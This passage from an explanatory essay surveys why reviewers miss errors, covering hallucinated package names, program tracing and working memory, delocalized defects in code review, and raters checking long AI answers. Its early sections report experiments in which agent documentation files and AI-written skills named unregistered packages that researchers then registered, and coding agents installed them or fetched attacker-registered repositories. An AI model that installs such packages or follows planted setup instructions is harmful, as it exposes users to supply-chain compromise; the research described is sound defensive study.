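Download counts don't show why people installed a package. Lanyado published a second package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads of the first came from automatic scanners, but that doesn't explain the rest. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* puts the number of downloads at more than 15,000 and notes that they may have come from generated code, bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes. A person who knew the tool's name could easily have guessed the wrong command without help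 from a model.

By February 2024, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project at Alibaba, also included the wrong command. Lanyado had registered the package in December 2023, so anyone at Alibaba who tested the command between those dates would have seen it succeed. Somebody may have read the name and believed it, but nobody has reported where the line came from or whether anyone reviewed it.

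Few people may have read the files that spread the name `react-codeshift`, so its wide spread does not necessarily mean that many reviewers missed the error. Eriksen traced the name to a single change in October 2025 that added 47 AI-written *skills* (files of instructions for agents) with no apparent human review. By January 2026 the name was in 237 public repositories. About 100 of them were copies of the whole original project, which a user can make without opening any files, and one user had put the skill containing the name into more than 30 repositories.

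Eriksen then registered the name and published a harmless package. After an initial burst of downloads from scanners, it got one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these daily downloads to agents following the skill. That is plausible, but the count would also include anyone who pasted the command into a terminal.

The command in the skill began with `npx`, which downloads and runs an npm package. Before installing a new package, `npx` shows its name and asks whether to proceed. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of MikroORM, a real database library, and running a command that named an unregistered package. The command failed, but Eriksen admits that if somebody had registered the name, "I would've just hit y." This would have been a knowledge miss, because Eriksen had typed the name and had no reason to doubt it. The mistake was in the documentation, though,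 and Eriksen doesn't say that a model made it.

The clearest evidence that agents install such packages comes from an experiment by Alon Hertz, described in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026). Many companies publish documentation files written for AI agents. Hertz found 120 such files that named packages or web domains nobody had registered. He registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens followed. The reports recorded which process had started each installation, and these were coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

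Unlike download counts, these records can show whether an agent or a person installed a package, but not whether a person approved the agent's command before it ran. Some of the names may have been outdated or mistyped rather than invented by a model.

Agents can also invent a name themselves and act on it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked coding assistants to download software projects by name, without specifying the owner. The researchers had already registered wrong owner names the assistants were likely to guess. The assistants fetched the researchers' version in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts, depending on the assistant. These projects were repositories, so the rates don't directly apply to registry packages. But they show that a user can type a correct request and still get something from an invented address that the user never saw.

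When an agent's work is reviewed, the reviewer may not be a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of pull requests written by agents had a recorded review, and that only agents had reviewed 58% of those. About 30% of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded human review, although people may have read others without commenting. Few of these pull requests would have added a package, since *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found a new dependency in only 1.3% of the agent-written pull requests it examined.

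None of this evidence shows how often developers who accept an invented package have read its name. Spracklen and colleagues tested no people and assumed that the attacker's targets trust the model completely. To tell whether developers believed the package was real or overlooked its name, researchers would have to record what the developers looked at before approving the code and ask what they knew about the package.

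### What defences reveal about the cause

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that retrieval, a defence that adds relevant information to the prompt, cut the average rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Missing facts therefore seem to explain a good part of the models' errors, though the result is not evidence about why developers accept them.

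Models also make errors they could have recognized. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four identified the names they had invented themselves with more than 75% accuracy. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents, which followed harmful installation instructions when told to set up a project but detected the same attacks when asked about them. In a human evaluator, this pattern would indicate an attention miss.

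The same paper tested a security prompt together with an automatic check of each package's name, source and version before installation. Together they closed most of the gap. The check works whether the developer believed the name, skipped it or never saw it, so we can't infer from its success which of these happened.

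## How much of a program can a reviewer trace in the head?

A developer can look up a suspicious package name in a few seconds, but a reader can find the neighbouring-directory hole in the path check only by following "/safedir_other/x" through the code until the file opens. Simulating a program step by step on a particular input is called *tracing*.

Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, ask their readers to work out what a short Python program prints. This one has the same structure, with different names and numbers:

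```python
def g(a, b, n):
    return b - n + a
n = 2 + 4
k = 9 - n
print(g(n, k, g(2, 7, k)))
```

The two assignments set `n` to 6 and `k` to 3. The last line is hard to trace because the inner call to `g` must be evaluated before the outer one. The reader must keep the outer call's first two arguments, 6 and 3, in mind while working out `g(2, 7, k)`. Inside `g`, `n` refers to the third argument, which is 3 in this call, rather than to the 6 assigned earlier. The inner call gives 7 − 3 + 2 = 6. In the outer call, `n` is that result, so the program prints 3 − 6 + 6 = 3.

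Anyone tracing this has to remember the variables' values, the current position, and which call is waiting for which result. Mistakes can be hard to notice because a wrong trace can still produce the right result. A reader who wrongly uses the original `n` in the inner call ends up with 6, but one who makes the same mistake in both calls ends up with the correct answer, 3.

### How many values can people hold?

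Crichton and colleagues ran four experiments, each with 15 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants had to pass a short test of tracing Python. They were told not to take notes, but they worked online and could have done so anyway.

The first experiment tested memory alone. Participants saw ten pairs such as `x = 4` for two seconds each, then had to give the value of every variable, in random order. They remembered an average of 6.5 values when the variables were single letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, which is not a significant difference. People varied widely, and five of the 15 averaged at least nine out of ten with both kinds of name, so the test was too short to find those five people's limits.

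The second experiment added arithmetic. Participants saw an 11-line program one line at a time, with lines such as `t = x - 1`. They typed the new variable's value, and the line disappeared. The round ended at the first wrong answer. After one exclusion, the 14 participants reached line 7.9 on average, which Crichton and colleagues convert into a capacity of 5.9 variables. This is not significantly below the 6.5 from the first experiment, but a real drop could easily go undetected in such small groups.

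The figure of 5.9 is also rough. Arithmetic slips may have ended some rounds early, which would make it too low, and participants may have forgotten variables that no later line used, which would make it too high.

Of the participants' 101 wrong answers, 53 were consistent with a swap between two variables. For example, if `x` is 7, `t` is 6 and `b` is 13, someone who answers 1 for `x - b` has probably used the value of `t` instead of `b`. The median swap came at line 7 and the median calculation error at line 3.5. Part of that gap could be coincidence, because an arithmetic slip is more likely to match a swap by chance when the participant has seen more values.

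Research on memory would predict swaps, though. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) showed students lists of two to eight words, each in its own frame on the screen, and asked which word had been in a given frame. Students made more errors with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list, so they had remembered the words but forgotten which frame each was in.

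A reviewer who forgets a value knows to look it up again, but one who swaps two values has less reason to doubt the number they remember, because it did occur in the program.

### Starting from the top or from the result

Reviewers usually have the code in front of them and can look again. In the third experiment, participants could view the whole program, but each line stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it. This showed which lines they read, and in what order. The programs were about as complex as this invented one:

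```python
a = 8
b = 5
c = 1
d = 4
s = a + b
u = c - d
x = u - s
```

A reader who starts from the top works out that `s` is 13, `u` is −3 and `x` is −16. A reader who starts from the result, on the last line, sees that `x` depends on `u` and `s`, and must remember `s` while going up to find `u`. Participants started from the top in 45% of the rounds and from the result in 55%. Nine of the 12 participants whose data Crichton and colleagues kept used the same strategy at least 70% of the time.

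When participants started from the result, they went back to each line 1.37 more times on average. Crichton and colleagues count these returns as working memory errors, but they are not wrong answers. Some may have been deliberate, since looking at a line again can take less effort than memorizing it. The experiment therefore shows that working backwards involves more rereading, but not whether it leads to more mistakes.

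In the fourth experiment, each calculation was in a separate function, and participants clicked buttons to view one function at a time. They began with the function that produces the final result in 46% of the rounds and with another function in the rest. This time the number of returns did not differ significantly between the two strategies. The buttons were in random order and didn't show which function called which, and many participants seem to have just clicked through them all.

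All four experiments used single-digit numbers or simple arithmetic, with no loops, conditions or variables that changed value. Real code is more demanding. Crichton and colleagues found functions in Python's standard library with up to 18 variables in use at once, although a reader rarely needs all of them for one step. Reviewers also often have to reason about conditions instead of particular numbers. To judge whether the path check works for every path, a reader has to remember after the `if` that the path begins with "/safedir". Crichton and colleagues expect this kind of tracing to strain memory even more, but they did not test it.

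### Why familiar code is easier to hold in mind

The average of about seven values seems to conflict with a well-known lower estimate. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argues that people can hold only three to five *chunks*, which are groups of items remembered as single units. He also argues that Miller's (1956) figure of seven was always a rough estimate.

The two numbers may measure different things. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, the limit of about four holds when people get little help from grouping or long-term memory. Crichton and colleagues' participants could group the pairs, for instance by noticing that two variables had the same value. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains, but for a reviewer the exact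 number matters less than how much code fits into one chunk.

An experienced programmer needs only one chunk for this loop:

```python
highest = 0
for t in temperatures:
    if t > highest:
        highest = t
```

It finds the highest temperature, and the programmer can remember that and read on. A beginner may have to follow `t` and `highest` through several rounds to see this. Hassan, Cunningham and Zilles (2023) discuss earlier studies in which novices gradually learned to describe code in larger pieces and to trace it without specific values.

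But chunking can also lead a reviewer to miss errors. The loop above wrongly returns 0 if every temperature is below zero. A programmer who recognizes the pattern may never check the starting value, while a beginner who works through a list of negative numbers will see the error. If the programmer would have caught the error when told to check the first line, this is an attention miss. Experience could therefore prevent some tracing misses but cause some attention misses.

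Crichton and colleagues used programs made of random arithmetic in their experiments, so an expert had no familiar patterns to recognize. Their results therefore apply better to reading unfamiliar code than to reviewing code in a well-known style.

### Tracing also takes knowledge

If knowledge makes chunks larger, a good memory should matter less to someone who knows a lot. In *Programming Skill, Knowledge and Working Memory Among Professional Software Developers*, Bergersen and Gustafsson (2011) studied how knowledge and working memory are related. According to the summary *What makes a great programmer?* (2011), 65 professionals spent two days on twelve Java tasks and filled in a long questionnaire on their knowledge of Java. Some also took tests of working memory, in which they memorized items such as letters while doing something else.

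Knowledge was the best predictor of programming skill, with a value of 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction. Once Bergersen and Gustafsson took knowledge into account, neither working memory nor experience improved the prediction. They conclude that a good working memory helps people acquire knowledge, which makes them better programmers.

The study is weak evidence that memory has no direct effect on reviewing. More than half of the participants had no memory scores, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The tasks also tested general programming skill, and tracing somebody else's code in the head may depend more on memory than those tasks did.

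Tracing also requires the more basic knowledge of what each line does. In *An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing*, Xie, Nelson and Ko (2018) gave students a Java program that sets `x` to 2 and `y` to 3 and then prints `x + y + "!"`. Java works from left to right, adding the two numbers before it attaches the text, so the output is "5!". A student who thinks Java turns everything into text first will answer "23!", however good their memory.

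So a wrong trace doesn't by itself indicate a tracing miss. Some misses fit both definitions. Suppose a reviewer loses track of a complicated loop and overlooks an error after it. Writing out the loop's steps would have led the reviewer to the error. Knowing that the loop sorts the list might have too, because the reviewer could then have skipped the steps.

### Do notes help?

Cunningham, Blanchard and colleagues (2017), in *Using Tracing and Sketching to Solve Programming Problems*, gave students in an introductory course questions about short programs, with scratch paper to use if they wished. One question asked for the final values of two variables after a loop much like this one:

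```python
x = 7
y = 2
z = 0
for n in range(1, 4):
    z = x
    x = n + y
    y = z - n
```

The loop makes nine changes to three variables, and after each change the reader has to use the new value and ignore the old one. On paper this takes a small table:

| | `z` | `x` | `y` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| After `n` = 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| After `n` = 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| After `n` = 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

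Across all the code-reading questions, students who listed the variables' values as they changed were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who wrote nothing. Students who copied out parts of the code were also right 60.7% of the time. These figures don't show that the notes caused the difference, because the better students may have taken better notes, and students wrote more on some questions than on others.

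Xie and colleagues spent five to ten minutes teaching 13 beginners to go through a program line by line and record every value in a table. Another 11 beginners used their own methods. The first group averaged 30.0 points out of 36 on six tracing problems, and the second averaged 24.6. The clearest gain was on a program with several variables and nested conditions, where 11 of the 13 who were taught the method got full marks.

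The overall result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and only in a test for improvement alone. A test for a difference in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The students also learned to read line by line and to use the table at the same time, so the benefit could have come from the reading rather than the table.

Reviewers could use the same method, but their tools don't encourage it. Crichton and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that GitHub's page for reviewing pull requests had no place for throwaway notes in the margin.

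### What if the reviewer can run the code?

A debugger pauses a running program and can show the current line, the values of the variables and the function calls that haven't returned yet. A reviewer who uses one hardly needs to remember any of this, so limits on working memory are a poor guide to what that reviewer can find. Hassan and Zilles (2021) observed that students scored significantly higher on tracing problems when they could run the code than on similar problems on paper.

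Those students knew which input to try, but a reviewer has to think of one that makes the program fail. Running the path check on "/safedir/notes.txt", for example, reveals no error. Hassan and Zilles propose a type of exam question closer to a reviewer's task, where students get the code and have to find a suitable input themselves.

People also don't always run code when they can. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, cite earlier studies in which programmers ran AI-written code less often than they looked it over, because running it took longer. They tested whether making code easier to run would help. Of 17 participants, mostly students, eight used an editor that constantly displayed the values at each line of a Python program. The other nine could run the code and add print statements.

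One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. Participants could choose from five AI-written solutions, all wrong. Three of the nine participants without the display accepted a solution that handled ties incorrectly, and nobody with the display did. One of the three never ran the code. The other two each ran only one solution, and one of them had relied on a false comment in the code that ties were resolved alphabetically. In a second task, which used a library for data tables, three participants without the display ran out of time before they could judge the solutions.

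With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant in either task. It is also unclear whether the display helped by relieving memory. Five of the eight participants who had it discovered the problem when they saw two pairs with the same count. The display showed them the intermediate values, but it also drew their attention to a tie they might never have thought to check for.

An AI model's explanation of the code might also help, but it gives the reviewer more to read. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, with Google's Gemini available for half of the programs. To measure mental effort, the students wore a small motor that vibrated every few seconds, and they pressed a button each time they felt it. They responded 11.2% more slowly on the tasks with Gemini, which suggests greater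 effort, but they did not rate those tasks as significantly more demanding.

The students didn't understand the code any better either, averaging 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz after reading with Gemini and 3.23 without it. The questions were easy enough that students got full marks about half the time, so the explanations might still help with harder code. The students also weren't looking for errors. Roughly a quarter read the explanations instead of the code, and a reviewer who does that can miss any error the explanation leaves out.

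## Why are errors spread across several parts of a program missed?

A reviewer can trace every function in a change correctly and still approve an error in the way two of them fit together. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, give an example from jEdit, a text editor written in Java. The change lets users rearrange the columns in the editor's file browser. One class stores the table's data and another displays it. Shortened, and with some names changed, the two pieces of code are:

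```java
// In the class that stores the data
void columnMoved(int from, int to) {
    Attribute moved = attributes.remove(from - 1);
    attributes.add(to - 1, moved);
}

// In the class that displays the table
void columnMoved(TableColumnModelEvent e) {
    model.columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
}
```

Each piece looks right by itself. The first is a function that moves an entry from one position in a list to another, and it expects the old position first. The second passes on the column's new position and then its old one, which would be correct if the function expected them in that order.

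Suppose columns 1 to 3 show size, date and type, and the size column moves to position 3. The list should become date, type, size, but because of the swap, the program moves the entry for column 3 to position 1, which gives type, size, date. If a column moves by only one place, the correct and swapped versions give the same result, so someone who tests only that case will see nothing wrong.

The swapped call is a delocalized defect, like the reused connection in curl. The term describes where the evidence is, not why a reviewer misses it. One reviewer reads the call and never checks what order the function expects, which is an attention miss. Another checks but has mixed up the order by the time they return to the call, which is a tracing miss. If the function belongs to a library the reviewer can't see, the same error can become a knowledge miss.

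### From scattered plans to scattered defects

In 1986, Stanley Letovsky and Elliot Soloway described *delocalized plans*. They used "plan" to mean a programmer's way of achieving one goal, and a plan is delocalized if its code is in several places. To keep a running total, for example, a program might set a variable to zero in one function, add to it in a second and print it in a third. Someone who reads only one of these functions has to guess the rest from what is nearby.

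Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, applied the idea to people looking for defects. Object-oriented programs divide the work among many classes with short functions, so the information needed to understand one line is often elsewhere in the code. In their first experiment, 47 students inspected Java code. The average detection rate was 51% for the nine delocalized defects and 76% for the other eleven. Both defects that nobody found were delocalized, but so was one of the two that everybody found.

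Students may have missed some of these defects because they lacked knowledge. Dunsmore and colleagues counted use of a class library as one sign of delocalization, so a student could miss a delocalized defect simply by not knowing what a library function returns.

Their second experiment, with 64 students, tested a more systematic way of reading. Students started with the classes that depended least on others and wrote a short description of what each function did, which they could then consult instead of remembering or rereading the function. On average, they did not find significantly more defects than students who read as they liked. Writing the descriptions took time, and the systematic readers got through the code once or twice, compared with two or three times for the others. Having fewer readings may have offset any help the descriptions gave to memory.

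The systematic readers did find some defects that all the others missed. Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, recommends that teams combine at least two ways of reading code.

### Does a better memory help?

If reviewers miss delocalized defects because they can't keep several parts in mind, people with more working memory should find more of them. Baum and colleagues tested this with 50 developers, 46 of them professionals. Each reviewed a small change to jEdit and then two large ones in random order, taking a median of 84 minutes in all. The experimenters had seeded 19 of the 22 defects in these changes and classed six of the 22 as delocalized.

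Afterwards, 45 of the developers took a memory test. They had to remember sequences of three to seven letters while solving a simple sum after each letter.

Reviewers with higher memory scores tended to find more delocalized defects (Kendall's tau = 0.24). Leaving out ties, the reviewer with the better memory found more of these defects in a little over 60% of all possible pairs of reviewers. For the other defects the correlation was −0.01, so memory made practically no difference.

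The first result is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but only in a test for a positive relationship. A test in both directions would give about 0.037, which is above the threshold of 0.025 that applied because Baum and colleagues were testing two hypotheses. People with good memories may also differ from others in ways the experimenters did not measure. But the true relationship may be stronger than the measured one, because participants scored so well on the memory test, with a median of 45 points out of 50, that their scores barely distinguished the best of them.

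Time mattered more than memory. The time a developer spent on the reviews correlated at 0.44 with the number of delocalized defects they found, compared with 0.28 for other defects. Extra time lets a reviewer compare more parts and recheck a comparison that went wrong, so this result fits both attention misses and tracing misses. More motivated reviewers may also have both spent longer and read more carefully.

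### Is it the spread or the size?

The averages that Baum and colleagues report for each code change make it possible to calculate how often reviewers caught each kind of defect:

| Code change | Lines shown | Separate parts | Delocalized defects caught | Other defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 76% (1 defect) | 50% (2 defects) |
| Large, A | 490 | 15 | 35% (2 defects) | 35% (7 defects) |
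| Large, B | 233 | 21 | 21% (3 defects) | 41% (7 defects) |

Delocalized defects had the lower detection rate only in change B, so these results don't support the idea that spread alone makes people miss an error. In the small change, reviewers caught the swapped call more often than two boundary errors that they could have found by reading a single function. There were only six delocalized defects, so one unusually easy or difficult example can decide a whole row, and the rates describe only this experiment.

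The size of the change seems to matter more. Both delocalized defects in change A were also calls with swapped arguments, and the catch rate for this kind of error fell from 76% in the small change to 35% in the large one.

Missing knowledge can't explain much of that drop. Of the 38 reviewers who caught the swap in the small change, 20 missed one of the swaps in change A and 23 missed the other. They had just shown that they could recognize this kind of error, and change A contained all the code they needed.

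The reviewers may never have compared the parts that together contain the error. Three parts can form only three pairs, while 15 parts can form 105, and a reviewer has to work out which pairs to compare. Reviewers also spent much less time on each line of change A, about 3 seconds compared with about 16 in the small change. Part of that difference is harmless, because change A included a lot of code that had only been moved.

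Overloaded memory is the other possible cause. If it were the main one, catch rates should have dropped most among reviewers with low memory scores. Baum and colleagues looked for this pattern and found nothing close to statistical significance, although an experiment this small could have missed it. They couldn't tell whether reviewers were overloaded or just put in less effort than the large changes required. Fatigue could also have contributed, since the small change always came first, but reviewers did about equally well on swaps in the first and second large reviews.

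AI reviewers don't rely on human working memory, but they too have trouble with bugs that aren't visible in the changed lines. Yang and colleagues found that the reviewers also caught fewer bugs in larger and more mixed changes. So at least some of the difficulty probably comes from working out which parts of the program belong together.

### Ordering, checklists and smaller changes

A review tool could do some of that work by showing related parts next to each other. In one comparison by Baum and colleagues, 18 developers each reviewed two large changes, one with related parts grouped and one with them further apart. Parts from the same file stayed together. The developers found a median of 8.7 defects per hour with the grouped order and 5.5 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). In a second comparison, where the order could also mix parts from different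 files, the medians were better with grouping, but the means were slightly better with related parts further apart.

Another option is to tell reviewers what to check. Researchers later gave the same three code changes to 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India, most of whom did not regularly review code. One group worked without help, and a second had a checklist of 18 items. A third had a guided version of the checklist, in which the tool highlighted each class or function to check in turn, so that developers had less to remember.

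The developers found only 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in change A and 2.4% in change B, so the comparison is weak. Reviewers in the original experiment found 59% in the small change and 35% in the large ones. The ordinary checklist was associated with better results and a lower reported mental load in change B. The guided version was associated with better results in the small change but, in one analysis, with worse results in change A.

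Developers who reported a higher load tended to find more defects in the small change. The researchers suggest that these developers were putting in the effort the task needed. Reducing the load therefore doesn't always help, especially for people who don't yet understand the code. On the large changes, the developers answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions correctly. A tool that highlights one function at a time might also discourage reviewers from comparing functions, which they need to do to find a swapped call.

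Splitting a large change into smaller ones is common advice. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) tested it with 28 developers and students, who reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a Java version of Pac-Man. One change moved some shared logic into a parent class, and the other gave one enemy a new behavior. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each.

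| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects caught, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Splitting the change did not help participants catch more defects. Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and di Biase and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes. Failing to connect parts of a program can also make a reviewer object to sound code. In one false alarm, a participant with the combined pull request wanted a method changed because they wrongly believed that only one class used it.

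The experiment is a weak test of whether splitting helps with delocalized defects. The combined change was already short, and one of its three defects was so hard that only one participant found it. Splitting by purpose also removes unrelated code without bringing related parts closer together. Putting the two halves of a delocalized defect into different pull requests could make it harder to find.

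### Security defects in Chromium OS

Large projects offer many more examples, although nobody controls what the reviewers see. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews in which people caught a security defect with 374 in which they approved one. All came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system with over 41 million lines of code. These are six of the fifteen kinds of defect they distinguished:

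| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to shut down or release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor synchronization | 109 | 13 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Poor control of access | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognize from a few lines, and to miss those that require running the code or understanding more of the program. The two kinds of resource error fit this conclusion. A reviewer can often see within one function that the code never releases some memory, but may have to know what another function did earlier to see that the code uses memory after releasing it.

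Synchronization defects don't fit this pattern as well. They occur when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, which can be very hard to trace, yet reviewers caught most of the examples. Paul and colleagues infer that Chromium OS developers know this subject well. If so, knowledge can make up for some of the difficulty of combining parts, perhaps because an experienced reviewer who sees shared data immediately asks what protects it.

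The table doesn't give catch rates because its two columns come from different sources. Paul and colleagues found the caught defects by searching review comments for words such as "race", "deadlock", "leak" and "strcpy" (a dangerous function) and checking the results by hand. The search favours defects that reviewers describe in those words. The missed defects came from a list of security bugs that developers had later fixed. An overlooked call to `strcpy` that no attacker can exploit may never appear on that list. The contrast between the kinds of defect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

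Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model of which reviews caught a defect. The best predictor was the number of directories in the change, with more directories lowering the odds that a review caught the defect. Changes that touched more directories also tended to have more files and more changed lines, and the model kept only the number of directories to represent all three, so it can't separate the effect of spread from that of size.

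Familiarity with the file seemed to help. Reviewers were more likely to catch the defect if they had done a larger share of that file's earlier reviews. Those with more reviews overall were less likely to catch it, which may be because experienced reviewers are overworked or get the more difficult changes. The odds of catching the defect were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix. Paul and colleagues think that people read bug fixes more cautiously. If so, some defects in other changes were missed because reviewers weren't paying enough attention.

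### Large changes written by agents

Coding agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, and many developers worry that reviewers have stopped reading closely. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to help analyze blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. One writer says that engineers with 200 AI-written pull requests to review are "skimming, not reading". Others say that AI-written code looks so polished that they lower their guard, or that nobody can explain why the code is the way it is. A missing explanation could matter a great deal when an error is spread across several parts of a program, because the author's intention often connects those parts. These are opinions about why errors are missed, and Agarwal and colleagues present the theory they built from them as one for others to test.

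They also found that, on GitHub, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the 14% typical of human-written ones. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. Agents' code appears to get more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Researchers also disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's.

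*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) measured review effort and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were catching more errors, that there were more errors to catch, or that the code was harder to understand.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) comes closer to counting misses, because it traced later bugs back to the merged pull requests that introduced them. At each of four stages of the projects' development, agents' pull requests were less likely than human ones to have introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last stage. The count may leave out many delocalized defects, which bug-tracing algorithms such as SZZ tend to overlook.

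Even with an accurate count of escaped bugs, researchers would need to know how many bugs the code contained before review to compare how well reviewers catch them in agents' code and in human code. Suppose 100 pull requests by agents contain 10 bugs and reviewers miss 8, while 100 by people contain 30 bugs and reviewers miss 12. Fewer bugs escape from the agents' code, but reviewers miss 80% of its bugs and only 40% of those in the human code.

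## What do raters miss in long factual answers?

The sentences of a long answer can conflict even if each looks right on its own. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked the chatbot LeChat to plan a trip to Japan for somebody who hoped to see the cherry blossom but could travel only in mid-May. LeChat suggested three cherry blossom festivals that take place at other times. It mentioned only at the end that most of the trees have finished flowering by mid-May.

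A rater can find this contradiction by comparing the passages, without knowing anything about Japan. Other kinds of error can require more, as further examples from the same study show:

- A false statement usually takes an outside source to detect. LeChat described a UNESCO "Charter on AI Education", adopted in May 2025, that does not exist.
- An unsupported step often shows in the text itself. ChatGPT wrote that a commitment scheme for doctors, voluntary at first, "directly benefits patients", but did not make clear how. If a step rests on a cited source, the rater has to read the source.
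- An omission may or may not take outside facts to notice. DeepSeek planned a journey to a meeting with spare time before departure but none on arrival, which a rater can notice by thinking the journey through. To notice that a medical answer leaves out a risk, the rater has to know about the risk.

In *DEER* (2025), a set of tests for AI research reports, an expert lists in advance what an adequate report should contain. A rater without the expert's knowledge can check for omissions by comparing the report with the list.

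### One score or many?

A rater can score a long answer as a whole or judge it piece by piece, but a single score reveals little about factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) score answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

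In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), raters scored chatbots' answers to medical questions for accuracy and then went through each answer section by section. The correlation between an answer's average score and the share of its sections that later checks found to contain an error was only −0.39. Among answers of one or two sections in which every section contained an error, the most common score was the highest possible. The mismatch partly reflects errors that raters missed in both steps, because a rater who overlooks an error in a section has no reason to lower the score for the whole answer.

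Judging a long answer piece by piece takes time. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each reviewed 20 records of research done by AI, containing about 8,800 separate actions and claims in total. One pass took 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per item. Yet *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single difficult claim in a research report can take hours to check.

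Splitting an answer into single facts can also change what it claims. *VeriFact* (2025) examined the output of SAFE, a program that splits answers this way and checks each fact with Google searches. Of 451 extracted facts, 12.7% were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. If "the drug is safe for adults who take no blood thinners" became "the drug is safe for adults", a rater who saw only the shorter version would be judging a claim the answer never made.

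Some evaluations give raters the whole report and a list of points to check. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators judged 3,695 points across 12 reports, about 300 per report. Two people judged each point and a third settled disagreements, so a mistake that both made would have gone uncorrected.

### Errors that raters could have looked up

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many said they check what AI models tell them, for example against other websites, but people who check still miss errors.

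*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and found errors in 52% of the answers. Of the wrong answers, 54% were based on a misunderstanding of the question, 36% stated something false and 28% contained faulty code, with some answers counted in more than one group. The study used the free version of ChatGPT available in 2023, so the error rate doesn't apply to current models.

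Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then judged some of these answers alongside human-written ones. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognize the wrong answers 39% of the time.

Seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between overlooking a wrong answer and knowing its topic. But the study had only 12 participants, who could skip unfamiliar topics, so this is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter. Participants may also have lacked time. They got through about five questions in 20 minutes, so they had about four minutes to judge two answers and fill in the ratings. They often missed errors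 that they could confirm only by running code or reading long documentation.

Disagreements with an automatic checker can also reveal raters' mistakes. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues compared their checker, SAFE, with crowdworkers on about 16,000 facts from AI-written biographies. The two agreed on 72% of the facts. The researchers then searched the web themselves to settle 100 of the disagreements, and sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the crowdworkers in 19. The crowdworkers had judged the facts against Wikipedia, so some may have lacked the evidence they needed, and some of their mistakes may have been false alarms about true facts that Wikipedia didn't mention. SAFE does much worse on harder material, and was right only 56% of the time on the research claims in *DeepFact*.

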